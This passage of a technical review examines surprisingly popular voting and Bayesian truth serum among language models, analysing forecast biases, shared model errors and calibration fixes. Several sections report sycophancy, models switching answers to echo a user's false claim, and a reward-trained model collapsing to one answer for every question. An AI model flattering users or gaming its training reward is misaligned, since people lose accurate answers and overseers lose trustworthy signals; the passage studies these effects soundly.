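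Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried weighting the votes by predicted popularity, and those results fit less well with near-unanimous voting. On BoolQ, this rule scored 66.9% for GPT-OSS-20B, 13 points below the majority, and 69.9% for Gemma-3-4B, about 9 points above it. If the rule only reweights the same 25 votes, near-unanimity should have kept its accuracy closer to the majority's.

The per-question data could settle the matter if they included, for each model and question, the number of "yes" votes, each of the 25 forecasts, and which forecasts were missing. Researchers could then count how many votes were nearly unanimous and check whether the forecast of the majority's share usually lay between 50% and the actual share. They could also check whether SP and majority voting selected the same answers. Equal accuracy does not prove that they did, because the two methods could be wrong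 on different questions.

#### The Com2Sense results

SP voting improved most over majority voting on Com2Sense. With GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 45.0%, compared with 38.9% for majority voting. It gained between 4 and 5 points with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, but lost about 2 points with Qwen3-235B.

These gains are hard to interpret because the underlying figures seem inconsistent. Single samples from GPT-OSS-20B were right 62.5% of the time, far more often than the majority of those samples. That is possible only if the correct answer received, on average, at least 39% of the votes on the questions where it lost. With votes that close, the majority answer would often differ between two sets of samples. Yet it changed with temperature in just 1.5% of Com2Sense cases, the lowest rate of the four benchmarks. A difference in how unclear replies were handled could account for the mismatch, but the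 gains deserve little weight until someone explains it.

### Missing forecasts and tied shares

The software that read the forecasts replaced missing values with 50%, which pulled the average forecast toward 50%. The prompt made missing values more likely by giving conflicting instructions, first to give "just a number" and then to reply in the form "YES:XX NO:XX". The software looked for a number directly after "YES", so it would have recorded a reply of only "60" as 50%.

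One missing forecast can decide the outcome when votes are nearly unanimous. Suppose 98% of votes are "yes" and the model forecasts 99% every time. "No" should win because "yes" falls short of its forecast. But if one of the 25 forecasts is missing and is counted as 50%, the average forecast drops to 97.04% and "yes" wins. The paper does not report how many forecasts were missing, so the size of this effect is unknown.

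Ties create a smaller distortion in the other direction. The rule selects "yes" only if its vote share is greater than the forecast, so if a model answered "yes" all 25 times and correctly forecast 100%, the rule would select "no". It would also select "no" if the model answered "no" every time and forecast that correctly.

### Accurate ranking without accurate levels

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found a strong correlation between predicted and actual vote shares, and concluded that models predict the crowd's answer much better than they identify the truth. The correlation shows that predicted shares rise and fall with actual shares, but surprisingly popular voting depends on whether each predicted share is above or below the actual share.

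Uniform pull of constant strength never lowers the correlation between votes and forecasts across two-answer questions, because it is a linear change. For example, three questions with "yes" votes of 4%, 50% and 96% and forecasts of 27%, 50% and 73% have a perfect correlation, although the forecasts have a pull weight of 0.5. On both lopsided questions, the majority answer's vote exceeds its forecast by 23 points.

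The researchers also compared each model's average forecast with its average agreement, but this comparison can miss the same problem. If the correct answer gets 98% of the vote on half the questions and 2% on the other half, and the forecasts are 90% and 10%, both averages are 50% even though every forecast understates the majority's share by 8 points.

### The pooled vote

Combining the five models gives the forecasts more influence over the result. If each model is nearly unanimous, the combined "yes" vote is close to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on how many models favor "yes". When four models answer "yes" and one answers "no", the "yes" vote is about 80%, so an average forecast of 75% "yes" selects "yes" and one of 85% selects "no". The prompt also suits this vote better, since the voters are now several language models.

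The paper charts the pooled accuracies but prints few of the numbers. It reports that reversing the SP rule would be right on 80% of the exam questions. Each question has two possible answers, so SP voting itself was right on the other 20%, or 7 of the 35 questions. The appendix nevertheless says that SP voting produces large gains on the exam.

The two statements are compatible if the gains are relative to majority voting. The text also mentions an accuracy of 5.7%, or 2 of 35, without naming the rule. If that was the majority's score, SP voting answered five more questions correctly. It must then have overturned between five and nine majorities, since it could have lost at most the two questions that the majority got right. On each of those overturned questions, the pooled forecast for the majority answer would have been higher than its vote share, which near-unanimity in single models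 tends to prevent.

The exam's makers kept questions that leading models answered incorrectly, so any rule that contradicts the models has an advantage on this exam. If the majority was right on 5.7% of the questions, reversing the majority would have been right on 94.3%. The reversed rule's 80% accuracy therefore does not mean that the surprise gap contains a hidden signal. A rule that contradicts the models would have no such advantage on BoolQ, where, according to the appendix, SP voting reduced accuracy by selecting answers that were surprisingly popular for reasons unrelated to the truth.

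Two smaller inconsistencies make the paper harder to check. The abstract refers to five benchmarks, but the text describes four. The stated total of 375,000 responses also exceeds the roughly 315,000 the described design would produce.

The team presented a later version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2026. Its summary keeps the main conclusion that polling more models usually does not make answers more truthful, and suggests treating agreement as a warning that a question may need checking against outside evidence.

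### Shared errors and the missing informed minority

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that SP voting fails because the models make the same mistakes and lack an informed minority. When several models got a question on a mathematics benchmark wrong, they gave the same incorrect answer 53% of the time. The researchers also showed the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which allows for how often each model picks each letter. The agreement therefore came from something about particular strings rather than a shared tendency to pick "A".

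Other studies confirm that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined results for 349 models in one collection and 71 in another, and found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

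Using models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If two models each accept a quarter of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both accept the same false claim from 13.0% to 11.1%. Gorbett and colleagues found these correlations for pairs from the same family and from different families, respectively, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. The measured rate of shared errors was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs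 (9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher.

#### Why shared errors are not a full explanation

Most people who get the Philadelphia question wrong make the same mistake, but SP voting can still correct it. Shared errors make the method fail only if they leave no informed voters or make a wrong answer more popular than voters predicted.

The first problem with single-model voting is that all 25 samples come from the same model, so a dissenting sample draws on no knowledge that the others lack. It may reflect better reasoning or a random error. If the samples are unanimous and wrong, the correct answer receives no votes, and no realistic forecast can make it surprisingly popular.

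When the majority of a pool of different models is wrong, a minority can still be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So at least one model was right in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong. Some of those answers could have been lucky guesses, and the failure of majority voting does not show whether SP voting would have found the others.

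A shared tendency to say "yes" could cause the second problem. Gorbett and colleagues found a systematic bias toward "yes" in models' written answers, which led models to sometimes accept both a claim and its opposite. If 80% of models wrongly answer "yes" because of this bias and the forecasters expect 70%, SP voting selects "yes". Both the votes and the forecasts contribute to this error. If the forecasters anticipated the bias and predicted 85%, SP voting would select "no".

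#### Separating bad votes from bad forecasts

The published results do not show whether SP voting's errors come from the lack of an informed minority or from poor forecasts, because either could make it agree with a wrong majority or overturn a correct one. Comparing predicted and actual votes does not resolve this, since even a forecast that matched the votes exactly could fail to identify the truth.

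An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the votes fixed and changing only the forecasts. Researchers could use questions with known answers to estimate what share of models vote "yes" when "yes" is true and when it is false, then set the forecast between those two shares. If SP voting still did no better than the majority on new questions, the votes would lack the necessary information. If it improved, the models' own forecasts would be at least part of the problem. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their data do not rule out forecast error, though their explanation remains plausible.

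Theoretical work by Ai and colleagues offers a different reason for the weak results. They prove that, in their setting, the correct answer's average lead is no larger under SP voting than under majority voting. They suggest that capable models have fewer of the systematic biases that SP voting corrects in people. Shared misconceptions matter much less in their explanation than in the one given by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues.

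### A test on code reviews

In a second experiment, reported in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Shuo L. Liu, 2026), four language models judged 871 code-review items and predicted one another's answers. SP voting was about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting. A smaller test on 150 questions from three general benchmarks showed the same pattern.

Liu compared the two rules on the same items with McNemar's test, which uses only the items where one rule is right and the other is wrong. The *p*-value for SP voting was 0.0078. An exact test gives this value when there are eight such items and the majority is right on all of them, because the chance of a result that one-sided is 2 × (1/2)⁸. Eight items are also 0.9% of 871, which matches the reported gap. If this reconstruction is right, SP voting changed whether the answer was correct on only eight of the 871 items, each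 time from right to wrong.

With four voters and two possible verdicts, SP voting cannot overturn a unanimous decision. It can overturn a three-to-one majority only if the average forecast for that majority is above 75%. Consensus compression could produce such a forecast, while uniform pull would make it less likely. In a two-to-two tie, the rule selects whichever answer the models predicted would be less popular, so it is wrong if the forecasts lean toward the correct answer. Liu blames shared training data, which makes the models' judgments less independent than the theory requires. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit one based on compressed forecasts.

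### Surprisingly likely answers

An earlier method applied the same idea to a single model without asking for forecasts. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, compared how probable a model finds an answer after a question with how probable it finds the same answer without one. For a question *q* and a response *r*, the score is

τ(*r*, *q*) = *P*(*r* | *q*) / *P*(*r* | "?").

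The denominator is the probability of the response after a bare question mark. It replaces the predicted share, and the numerator replaces the vote share, so this is a form of the ratio rule. One of Goel's examples is the question of which Dutch city is the seat of government. Amsterdam is a more common answer to questions about Dutch cities in general, and dividing by a prior probability can compensate for that and favour The Hague.

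Goel tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Each question has several prepared answers, and a model's choice is the one with the highest score. The table compares choosing the most probable answer, the most probable answer after adjusting for length, and the surprisingly likely answer.

| Model | Most probable | Most probable, adjusted for length | Surprisingly likely |
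|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The gains for the LLaMA-2 models are smaller than they first appear. A long answer has a low probability because it contains more words, and the ratio largely corrects for this. Adjusting for length alone raises LLaMA-2 7B from 34% to 54%, compared with 58% for the ratio. Length does not explain the improvement for GPT-2 XL. The questions also average about 3.5 correct answers out of 7.6, so a random choice would be right roughly 46% of the time.

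The benchmark favours methods that avoid the obvious answer, much as questions that the majority gets wrong favour SP voting. Goel therefore tried two sets of everyday reasoning problems that do not target misconceptions. The ratio usually helped on these too, but less. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy rose from 82% to 83% on one set and from 77% to 82% on the other.

The method did worse where an ordinary answer was correct. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy fell from 86% to 29% on questions about logical falsehoods, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, and from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation. In several of the categories with losses, the correct answer was often "I have no comment". This reply could follow almost any question, so it has a high prior probability, which lowers the ratio even when the reply is right.

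Subtracting the two probabilities instead of dividing them brought almost no benefit. For LLaMA-2 7B the result was 32%, close to the 34% from choosing the most probable answer. A complete sentence has a tiny probability, and usually a much smaller one without the question, so subtracting the second from the first barely changes the score.

Goel's method also responds differently to sharpened probabilities. In SP voting, an error in the forecasts leaves the votes unchanged, but in Goel's method both probabilities come from the same model. If training sharpened both by the same exponent, every ratio would be raised to that power, apart from a constant factor, and the selected answer would stay the same. The answer could change if the two probabilities were distorted by different amounts. Goel used only base models, so the experiment does not show how instruction tuning affects the method.

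## Biased forecasts in Bayesian truth serum scores

A biased forecast harms a surprisingly popular (SP) vote only if it changes the winner. Bayesian truth serum (BTS) also compares votes with forecasts, but it gives every respondent a score, so even a small bias changes the score for each answer. Drazen Prelec proposed the method in 2004 to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. Mytsyk and colleagues used the same scores to train language models.

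### The two scores

Each respondent gives an answer and a forecast, and the total score has two parts. For someone who gives answer *k*, the information score is

ln(*v*ₖ / *g*ₖ),

where *v*ₖ is the answer's vote share and *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for it. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) The score is positive if the answer is more common than forecast.

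The prediction score depends on the respondent's own forecast, *q*:

Σᵢ *v*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *v*ᵢ).

The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Respondents' own forecast errors therefore lower their prediction score, while other people's errors raise or lower their information score. A respondent's own forecast also enters the geometric mean of forecasts used in the information score, but in a large group it has little effect. If the two scores have equal weight, everyone's total scores add up to zero.

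Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a question about exaggerating tax deductions to explain why the scoring should reward honesty. People treat their own behaviour as evidence about others, so those who exaggerate think it is more common than those who don't. An exaggerator expects the average forecast of "yes" answers to be too low, because it includes the forecasts of honest taxpayers, and so expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. Honest taxpayers likewise expect "no" to be surprisingly common, so each group expects to score best by telling the truth.

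### Scores under biased forecasts

In the Philadelphia example, 80% vote yes and 20% vote no. The table assumes that everyone makes the same forecast, first unbiased and then with each error.

| Forecast | Predicted "yes" share | Information score for "no" (minority) | Information score for "yes" (majority) | Everyone's prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 92% | +0.92 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
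| Uniform pull, λ = 0.5 | 71% | −0.37 | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Consensus compression, γ = 1.5 | 97.5% | +2.08 | −0.20 | −0.26 |

Uniform pull reverses the signs of the scores, so the people who know about Harrisburg lose and the majority gains. Compression doesn't change the signs, but it more than doubles the minority's score. As under the ratio rule, the effect is uneven because compression lowers the forecast for "no" by a factor of 3.2 but raises the forecast for "yes" by only 6%.

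The prediction score does not reliably penalise harmful flattening of forecasts. Here the flattened forecast earns the best prediction score of the three, because 71% is closer to the actual vote than 92% is. Honest forecasts earn the most on average over the worlds a respondent considers possible, but a flatter forecast can earn more on a question where an informed minority is right.

Disagreement among forecasters also tends to raise information scores, because the scores use the geometric mean of the forecasts, which is never above the ordinary average. In the original example, those who voted "yes" forecast 95% "yes", and those who voted "no" forecast 80%. The ordinary average forecast for "no" is 8%, but the geometric mean is 6.6%, which raises the information score for "no" from 0.92 to 1.11. With enough disagreement, both answers can have positive scores.

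### Honesty is more fragile than selection

The proof that honest answers have the highest expected score assumes that everyone else answers truthfully and makes perfect Bayesian forecasts. In the two-worlds example, where either 90% or 60% of people vote "yes", a person whose evidence points to "no" expects an information score of +0.17 for answering "no" and −0.12 for answering "yes" if forecasts are ideal. But if everyone else's forecasts have a pull weight above about 0.24, "yes" has the higher expected score for this person. If their forecasts are instead sharpened with γ above about 1.31, a person whose evidence points to "yes" has a higher expected score for answering "no".

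SP selection in the same example withstood a pull of about 0.57 and an exponent of about 1.87. It only has to be right in the actual world, while a respondent who doesn't know which of the two possible worlds is actual must average the scores over both. Forecasts can therefore be good enough to select the correct answer from honest votes and still give some voters a reason to lie.

BTS has worked with human forecasts even though they are far from ideal. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, they recognised. They told some participants that the third with the highest BTS scores would each receive $25, while in the control group a random third received the money. The BTS participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items but about as many real ones, even when the researchers also paid 10 cents for every item participants said they recognised.

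Part of that effect could have come from the instructions, which told the BTS group that they would earn more by answering honestly. But in a later experiment, the researchers paid participants by BTS score without explaining the score, and participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Contrary to the theory, the predictions of like-minded people varied considerably, but the researchers did not vary the forecast errors to test how large they could get before the incentive failed.

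### Forecasts near zero

As the forecast for an answer approaches zero, its information score grows without limit. If 20% of people vote "no", a forecast of 1% gives them a score of 3.0, and a forecast of 0.1% gives them 5.3. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else predicted, and the information score becomes infinite. The person who made that forecast gets a prediction score of negative infinity. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) identifies this as a basic weakness of the formula.

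The usual remedy is to set a floor for forecasts, and its level matters. Suppose 63 of 64 people forecast 8% for "no" and one forecasts zero.

| Treatment of the zero forecast | Geometric mean for "no" | Information score for "no" | Prediction score of the person who forecast zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to 1% | 7.7% | +0.95 | −0.43 |
| Raised to one in a trillion | 5.4% | +1.31 | −5.03 |

Mytsyk and colleagues used a floor of one in a trillion, although their models gave forecasts as whole percentages. A reply of "0" therefore counted as ten billion times smaller than a reply of "1", a difference that is unlikely to reflect the model's estimates.

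Another option is to smooth every forecast by mixing in a little of an equal split, which is a deliberate uniform pull. With two answers and λ = 0.02, no forecast can fall below 1%, so no information score can exceed ln(100), or 4.6. This barely helps with ordinary compression, since the minority's score of 2.08 in the first table falls only to 1.76. A pull strong enough to cancel the compression would flatten unbiased forecasts too much. Prelec's formula for small groups uses a different kind of smoothing, adding one to the count of votes, which prevents vote shares of zero but not forecasts of zero.

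Witkowski and Parkes's robust version of BTS, which handles questions with two answers, doesn't use logarithms. It takes a second respondent's forecast for "yes", *y*, and moves it up by δ if the first respondent answered "yes" or down by δ if they answered "no", where δ is the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*. A quadratic rule then scores the adjusted forecast against a third respondent's answer, giving a result between 0 and 1.

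If everyone makes the same forecast *y* and a fraction *v* votes "yes", the expected advantage of answering "yes" over "no" is 4δ(*v* − *y*). As in SP selection, the sign depends on whether *v* exceeds *y*, so uniform pull can still reverse it. In the Philadelphia example, "no" leads by 0.04 with unbiased forecasts, and "yes" leads by 0.10 with λ = 0.5. Compression has a different effect than in ordinary BTS because it shrinks δ. With γ = 1.5, the lead for "no" drops to 0.02 instead of growing.

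### BTS as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues wanted to reduce sycophancy without giving the model the correct answers. They had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement in which a user pushes an opinion. They checked the questions and used 800 for training. For each question, SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, produced 64 responses, each containing an answer and a forecast. Each response's reward was its BTS score, computed from the group of 64. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes responses more likely if they score above their group's average and less likely if they score below it.

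Bayesian truth serum needs a large group because its guarantee that honest answers have the highest expected score can fail in small ones. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three respondents in which an honest answer has an expected total score of −0.45 and a dishonest one +0.30.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked each of 100 test questions with and without the user's statement and counted how often the answer changed. Training reduced this rate from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the statement rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell from 97% to 95%. The table compares these results with those of other rewards and three published methods, all using the same base model and a prompt that does not ask for a forecast.

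| Training method | Needs correct answers | Change in sycophancy (points) | Change in accuracy under pressure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | No | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | No | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | No | −14 | +11 |
| Robust BTS | No | +11 | −13 |
| Peer truth serum | No | −15 | +14 |
| Reward for correct answers | Yes | −18 | +17 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | Yes | −23 | +22 |
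| Pinpoint tuning of selected attention heads | Yes | −21 | +19 |
| SMART, which trains on searched reasoning paths | Yes | −6 | 0 |

BTS nearly matched the best methods that use correct answers, but it needed roughly 80 times as much computation as the two fine-tuning methods. Each experiment ran only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

The effect was also weaker when the researchers repeated the training with Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Of these, only Phi-3-mini became significantly less sycophantic on the true-or-false questions, and only with the prompt that asks for a forecast. The researchers chose Phi-3-mini's saved version by hand, because their automatic rule had picked one that always gave the same answer. In separate training on conversations where the user kept objecting, all five models held their positions longer on average, and the increase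 was significant for three of them.

#### What the comparisons suggest about forecasts

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic answer scores lower than an honest one in a large group, provided that the forecasts match how the group actually behaves. If the forecasts instead describe a group that answers honestly, the sycophantic answer can score higher. Suppose 80% of responses would honestly answer "true", and every forecast is 80% "true", but half of the responses repeat the user's claim that the answer is "false". The vote is then 40% "true" and 60% "false". "False" gets an information score of ln(0.6/0.2), or +1.10, and "true" gets −0.69.

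The researchers therefore expected sycophancy to rise early in training, before the forecasts had adjusted, and then fall. This happened in four of the five runs that used parts of the BTS score, but not in the run that rewarded correct answers. Each setup was run only once, so this could be noise.

The run that used only the information score comes closest to a test of bad forecasts, because nothing in its reward kept them accurate. When the prompt asked for a forecast, the model came to give the same answer to every question, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. That fits the theory. But the theory cannot explain why the prediction score alone worked almost as well as the full score, since the prediction score does not depend on the response's own answer. Possibly, responses in the majority also tend to make better forecasts, so rewarding the forecast rewards the answer that comes with it.

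Peer truth serum, which uses no forecasts, worked about as well as BTS. It rewards a response for matching another response's answer, and rewards it more if that answer has been rare in the model's earlier responses. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy, since robust BTS lacks it and failed. But robust BTS also bases each score on only two other responses, which makes the reward much noisier. The formula above implies that robust BTS should on average favour the same answer as BTS when all forecasts are the same, so noise is a plausible explanation for its failure.

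#### When the answers agree but the forecasts don't

Mytsyk and colleagues observe that a group receives generous scores when its answers have collapsed onto one option but its forecasts have not. If all 64 responses answer "true" and forecast 70% for "true", each earns an information score of ln(1/0.7), or +0.36, simply for agreeing. The forecasts are flat relative to the answers, as they were in SP voting among language models when votes were nearly unanimous.

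Each of those responses has a prediction score of ln(0.7), or −0.36, which cancels its information score of 0.36 and makes the total zero. All the rewards are equal, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. If the forecasts vary, the responses with forecasts closest to 100% get the highest rewards, so training improves the forecasts but gives no incentive to change the shared answer.

Flat forecasts do more harm when a few responses differ from the majority. In one group from the study, 62 responses rejected a stereotype about the people of Cape Verde, one accepted it, and one was unreadable. The paper prints two forecasts of acceptance, 57% and 60%. If all 63 readable responses had forecast 60%, the total score would be +0.07 for each response that rejected the stereotype and −4.46 for the one that accepted it. Accurate forecasts would have given both answers an information score of about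 zero. The pressure toward unanimity helps here because the majority is right, but it would be just as strong if 62 responses had repeated a user's false claim.

#### Forecasts about a different population

The prompt asked what percentage of "people on Earth" would answer "true", but the reward compared the forecast with the model's own 64 responses. Mytsyk and colleagues treat human opinion as a stand-in for the behaviour of this group of responses and acknowledge that they did not verify this assumption. A response can therefore lose reward even if its forecast of human opinion is accurate.

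For example, one group in the training data was asked whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, after the user claimed that Erdenet was. The paper prints three responses, all of which reason that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and then answer "false". Two forecast that 95% of people would answer "true", and one forecast 50%. If these three were the whole group, the response that forecast 50% would get a total score of +1.54, and the other two would get −0.77 each. Even if 95% of people really would answer "true", training would favour the forecast of 50%, because it is closer to the share of the model's own responses that answered "true".

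Mytsyk and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with the groups' actual answers, so their results do not show whether the forecasts were too flat or too sharp, or whether they improved during training. The saved responses would be enough to check this. Measuring the effect of a bias would take new training runs that use the same questions and model but distort the forecasts by a known λ or γ before computing the reward.

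## Ways to correct or replace biased forecasts

If the size of a forecast's bias is known, inverting the error formula removes the bias. Measuring it is harder, because surprisingly popular (SP) voting needs forecasts that match how people expect others to answer, and most calibration data include only people's own answers. Other methods rely less on stated forecasts or do without them.

### Inverting the formulas

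For a question with *k* answers, this formula undoes uniform pull:

*p* = (*p*′ − λ/*k*) / (1 − λ).

Suppose a model with a pull weight of λ = 0.5 forecasts that 71% of people will say Philadelphia is the capital. The corrected forecast is (0.71 − 0.25)/0.5, or 92%, which makes "no" the winner again.

Dividing by 1 − λ also enlarges every other error in the forecast. With λ = 0.5, a 5-point error in the stated share becomes 10 points. A stated 66% would become 82%, barely above the vote, and a stated 76% would become an impossible 102%. The correction is this fragile because the flattening had already shrunk a 12-point gap to 6 points on the model's scale.

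The estimate of λ can be rough. In this example, any estimate above 0.30 restores the correct answer, although estimates above 0.58 give a share of more than 100%.

Raising each share to the power 1/γ and rescaling the shares to sum to 100% undoes consensus compression. With γ = 1.5, a forecast of 97.5% becomes 92%. Machine learning researchers call this temperature scaling, with a temperature equal to γ. It leaves shares of 0% and 100% unchanged, so it cannot correct a forecast based on simulated respondents who all gave the same answer.

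*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used temperature scaling because most models, especially very large ones, put almost all their probability on one answer. The researchers fitted a separate temperature for each model and set of exam questions. They used the same data for fitting and evaluation, so their results show the best this correction could do.

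*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) explains that a higher temperature also moves the average answer on an ordered scale toward the middle. If answers 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale have shares of 5%, 15% and 80%, a temperature of 2 lowers the average from 4.75 to 4.45. This improves the forecast only if the original shares were too concentrated.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared three corrections on 2,000 texts that people had labelled by emotion, testing each on texts left out of the fitting. Isotonic regression, which fits a separate rising curve for each label, worked best. Subtracting a model's average bias for each label reduced the error by about 10% for two models but could increase it for a third.

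Unlike λ and γ, corrections for individual labels can change which answer leads, and they could correct a model that leans toward "yes" on every question. But they require labels that keep the same meaning across questions, and most multiple-choice questions don't have such labels.

### Learning the correction from survey data

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used regression to estimate the shape of the correction. They collected forecasts from 15 models for 92 survey questions and paired each predicted share with the real one. They fitted a separate regression for each combination of model, survey, prompt type and method of asking, using 80% of the questions.

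The alignment score, which is 100 for a perfect match, rose in 94.8% of the combinations. The average change was 16.3 points. With a prompt that didn't mention a demographic group, the five main models' average score rose from 80 to 85 when they stated percentages, and from 64 to 85 when they gave repeated single answers. One to ten example distributions could be enough for the fit.

Part of the gain may come from the regression flattening the forecasts. If a model's forecasts contain no useful information, the regression does best by predicting the same average share for every answer, which becomes an equal split after rescaling. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for that prompt are exactly 80.3. They come from four models, and the uncorrected scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The regression would produce identical scores if it ignored the forecasts and returned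 equal shares, which would turn SP voting into plurality voting.

A single correction also adjusts every question in the same way, but Gong and colleagues found that the error depends on the topic and the group. Another option is to train the model on survey results, but the survey-tuned models in MindVote forecast social media polls less accurately than general-purpose models did.

### Choosing the calibration target

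All of these corrections fit the model's forecasts to people's answers. SP voting needs the forecast that voters would make on average, so fitting to their answers can erase the surprise gap. Suppose a model forecasts 92% "yes" on the Philadelphia question, matching the voters' average forecast, and all the calibration questions resemble that one. Judged against the actual vote of 80% "yes", the model appears to have a γ of about 1.76. Correcting for this lowers its forecast to 80%, which leaves no gap between the forecast and the vote.

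A balanced set of calibration questions limits the damage. In the two-worlds example, if half the questions have votes of 60% and half have votes of 90%, the single forecast with the smallest squared error is the ideal 75%, so fitting changes nothing. If three quarters have votes of 60%, the best fit drops to 67.5%, which made wrong selections about four times as likely in the earlier calculation.

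Corrections that use the question's text are riskier because they can learn which questions people tend to get wrong and thereby close the surprise gap.

Calibrating to people's own forecasts is safer, but it requires questions on which people have both voted and predicted the vote. The seven studies by Prelec and colleagues contain 490 such questions. Human forecasts also have errors, and a model fitted to the trivia study would learn to predict close to 50% most of the time.

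### Forecasting what people believe about others

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) tested whether models can predict people's beliefs about each other. They used a survey that asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what percentage of others in their country would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed only 43% were.

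Four models estimated the average belief in each country. The table gives their average errors in percentage points, first when the prompt named only the country and then when it also gave the share of people who were actually willing.

| Model | Country name only | With actual willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
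| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The extra information made two models worse because they moved their estimates too far toward actual willingness. When a fuller prompt added economic and demographic data, the gap between willingness and belief averaged 14.2 points in Gemini's estimates and 15.4 in GPT-4o mini's, compared with a real gap of 28.7 points. Both models lost about half of the surprise gap, even though no one had calibrated them to the votes. Claude's estimates kept nearly all of it, with an average gap of 27.3 points.

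Neither error formula could have turned 69% into 43%, because both keep the leading answer in front.

Ordinary regressions on the same country data did about as well as Claude. Their errors were 4.7 to 4.8 points on countries left out of the fitting, compared with 4.6 for Claude. The survey results came out in early 2024, before the training cutoff of every model except GPT-4o mini, so some models may have seen them. However, attaching the wrong country's name to the data barely changed the errors, which is evidence against the models having relied on recalled results.

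The models ranked similarly for beliefs about 24 American climate policies. Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's 17.0, while Gemini gave no predictions. All of these questions concern opinions about one subject. Powdthavee and Geiger did not test factual questions, where the forecaster has to know which mistakes people expect others to make.

### Inverse Surprising Popularity

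Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), which Ai and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses no stated forecasts. The method has four steps:

1. Shuffle the answer options on each question and have every model answer all the questions.
2. For each pair of models, count how often one chooses a given option when the other chooses a given option.
3. For the question at hand, suppose that each model had given a different answer from its real one, and use the counts to work out how many votes each answer would then be likely to get.
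4. Subtract these expected votes from the actual votes and select the answer with the largest difference.

SP voting based on the same counts differs only in the third step, where it uses the models' real answers.

With two possible answers, that change reverses the sign of the correction. Models agree with each other more often than chance, so each vote for an answer raises that answer's expected vote under SP and lowers it under ISP. If the models have no preference for either option label, both methods reduce to weighted votes. ISP weights each model by its average rate of agreement with the others, while SP uses its average rate of disagreement.

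In the earlier example of two reliable models and two that guess, the reliable models always agree with each other and agree with each guesser half the time, so their average agreement is 2/3. The guessers' average is 1/2. When both guessers are wrong, ISP gives the correct answer a total weight of 4/3 and the wrong one 1. SP gives them 2/3 and 1, so it selects the wrong answer.

The reversal makes sense if, as Ai and colleagues argue, capable models have few of the human biases that SP voting corrects. But ISP favours models that usually agree with the rest, so an informed minority that often dissents would lose influence.

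#### Results

The table gives accuracy for the strongest model from each of four families. The UltraFeedback task is to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and MMLU has four-option exam questions. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, and the task is to predict whether a pregnant woman or new mother will listen to her next automated health message. The last column gives results for a related method that estimates each model's accuracy from the agreement counts and gives more accurate models more weight.

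| Dataset | Majority | SP | ISP | Weighted by estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
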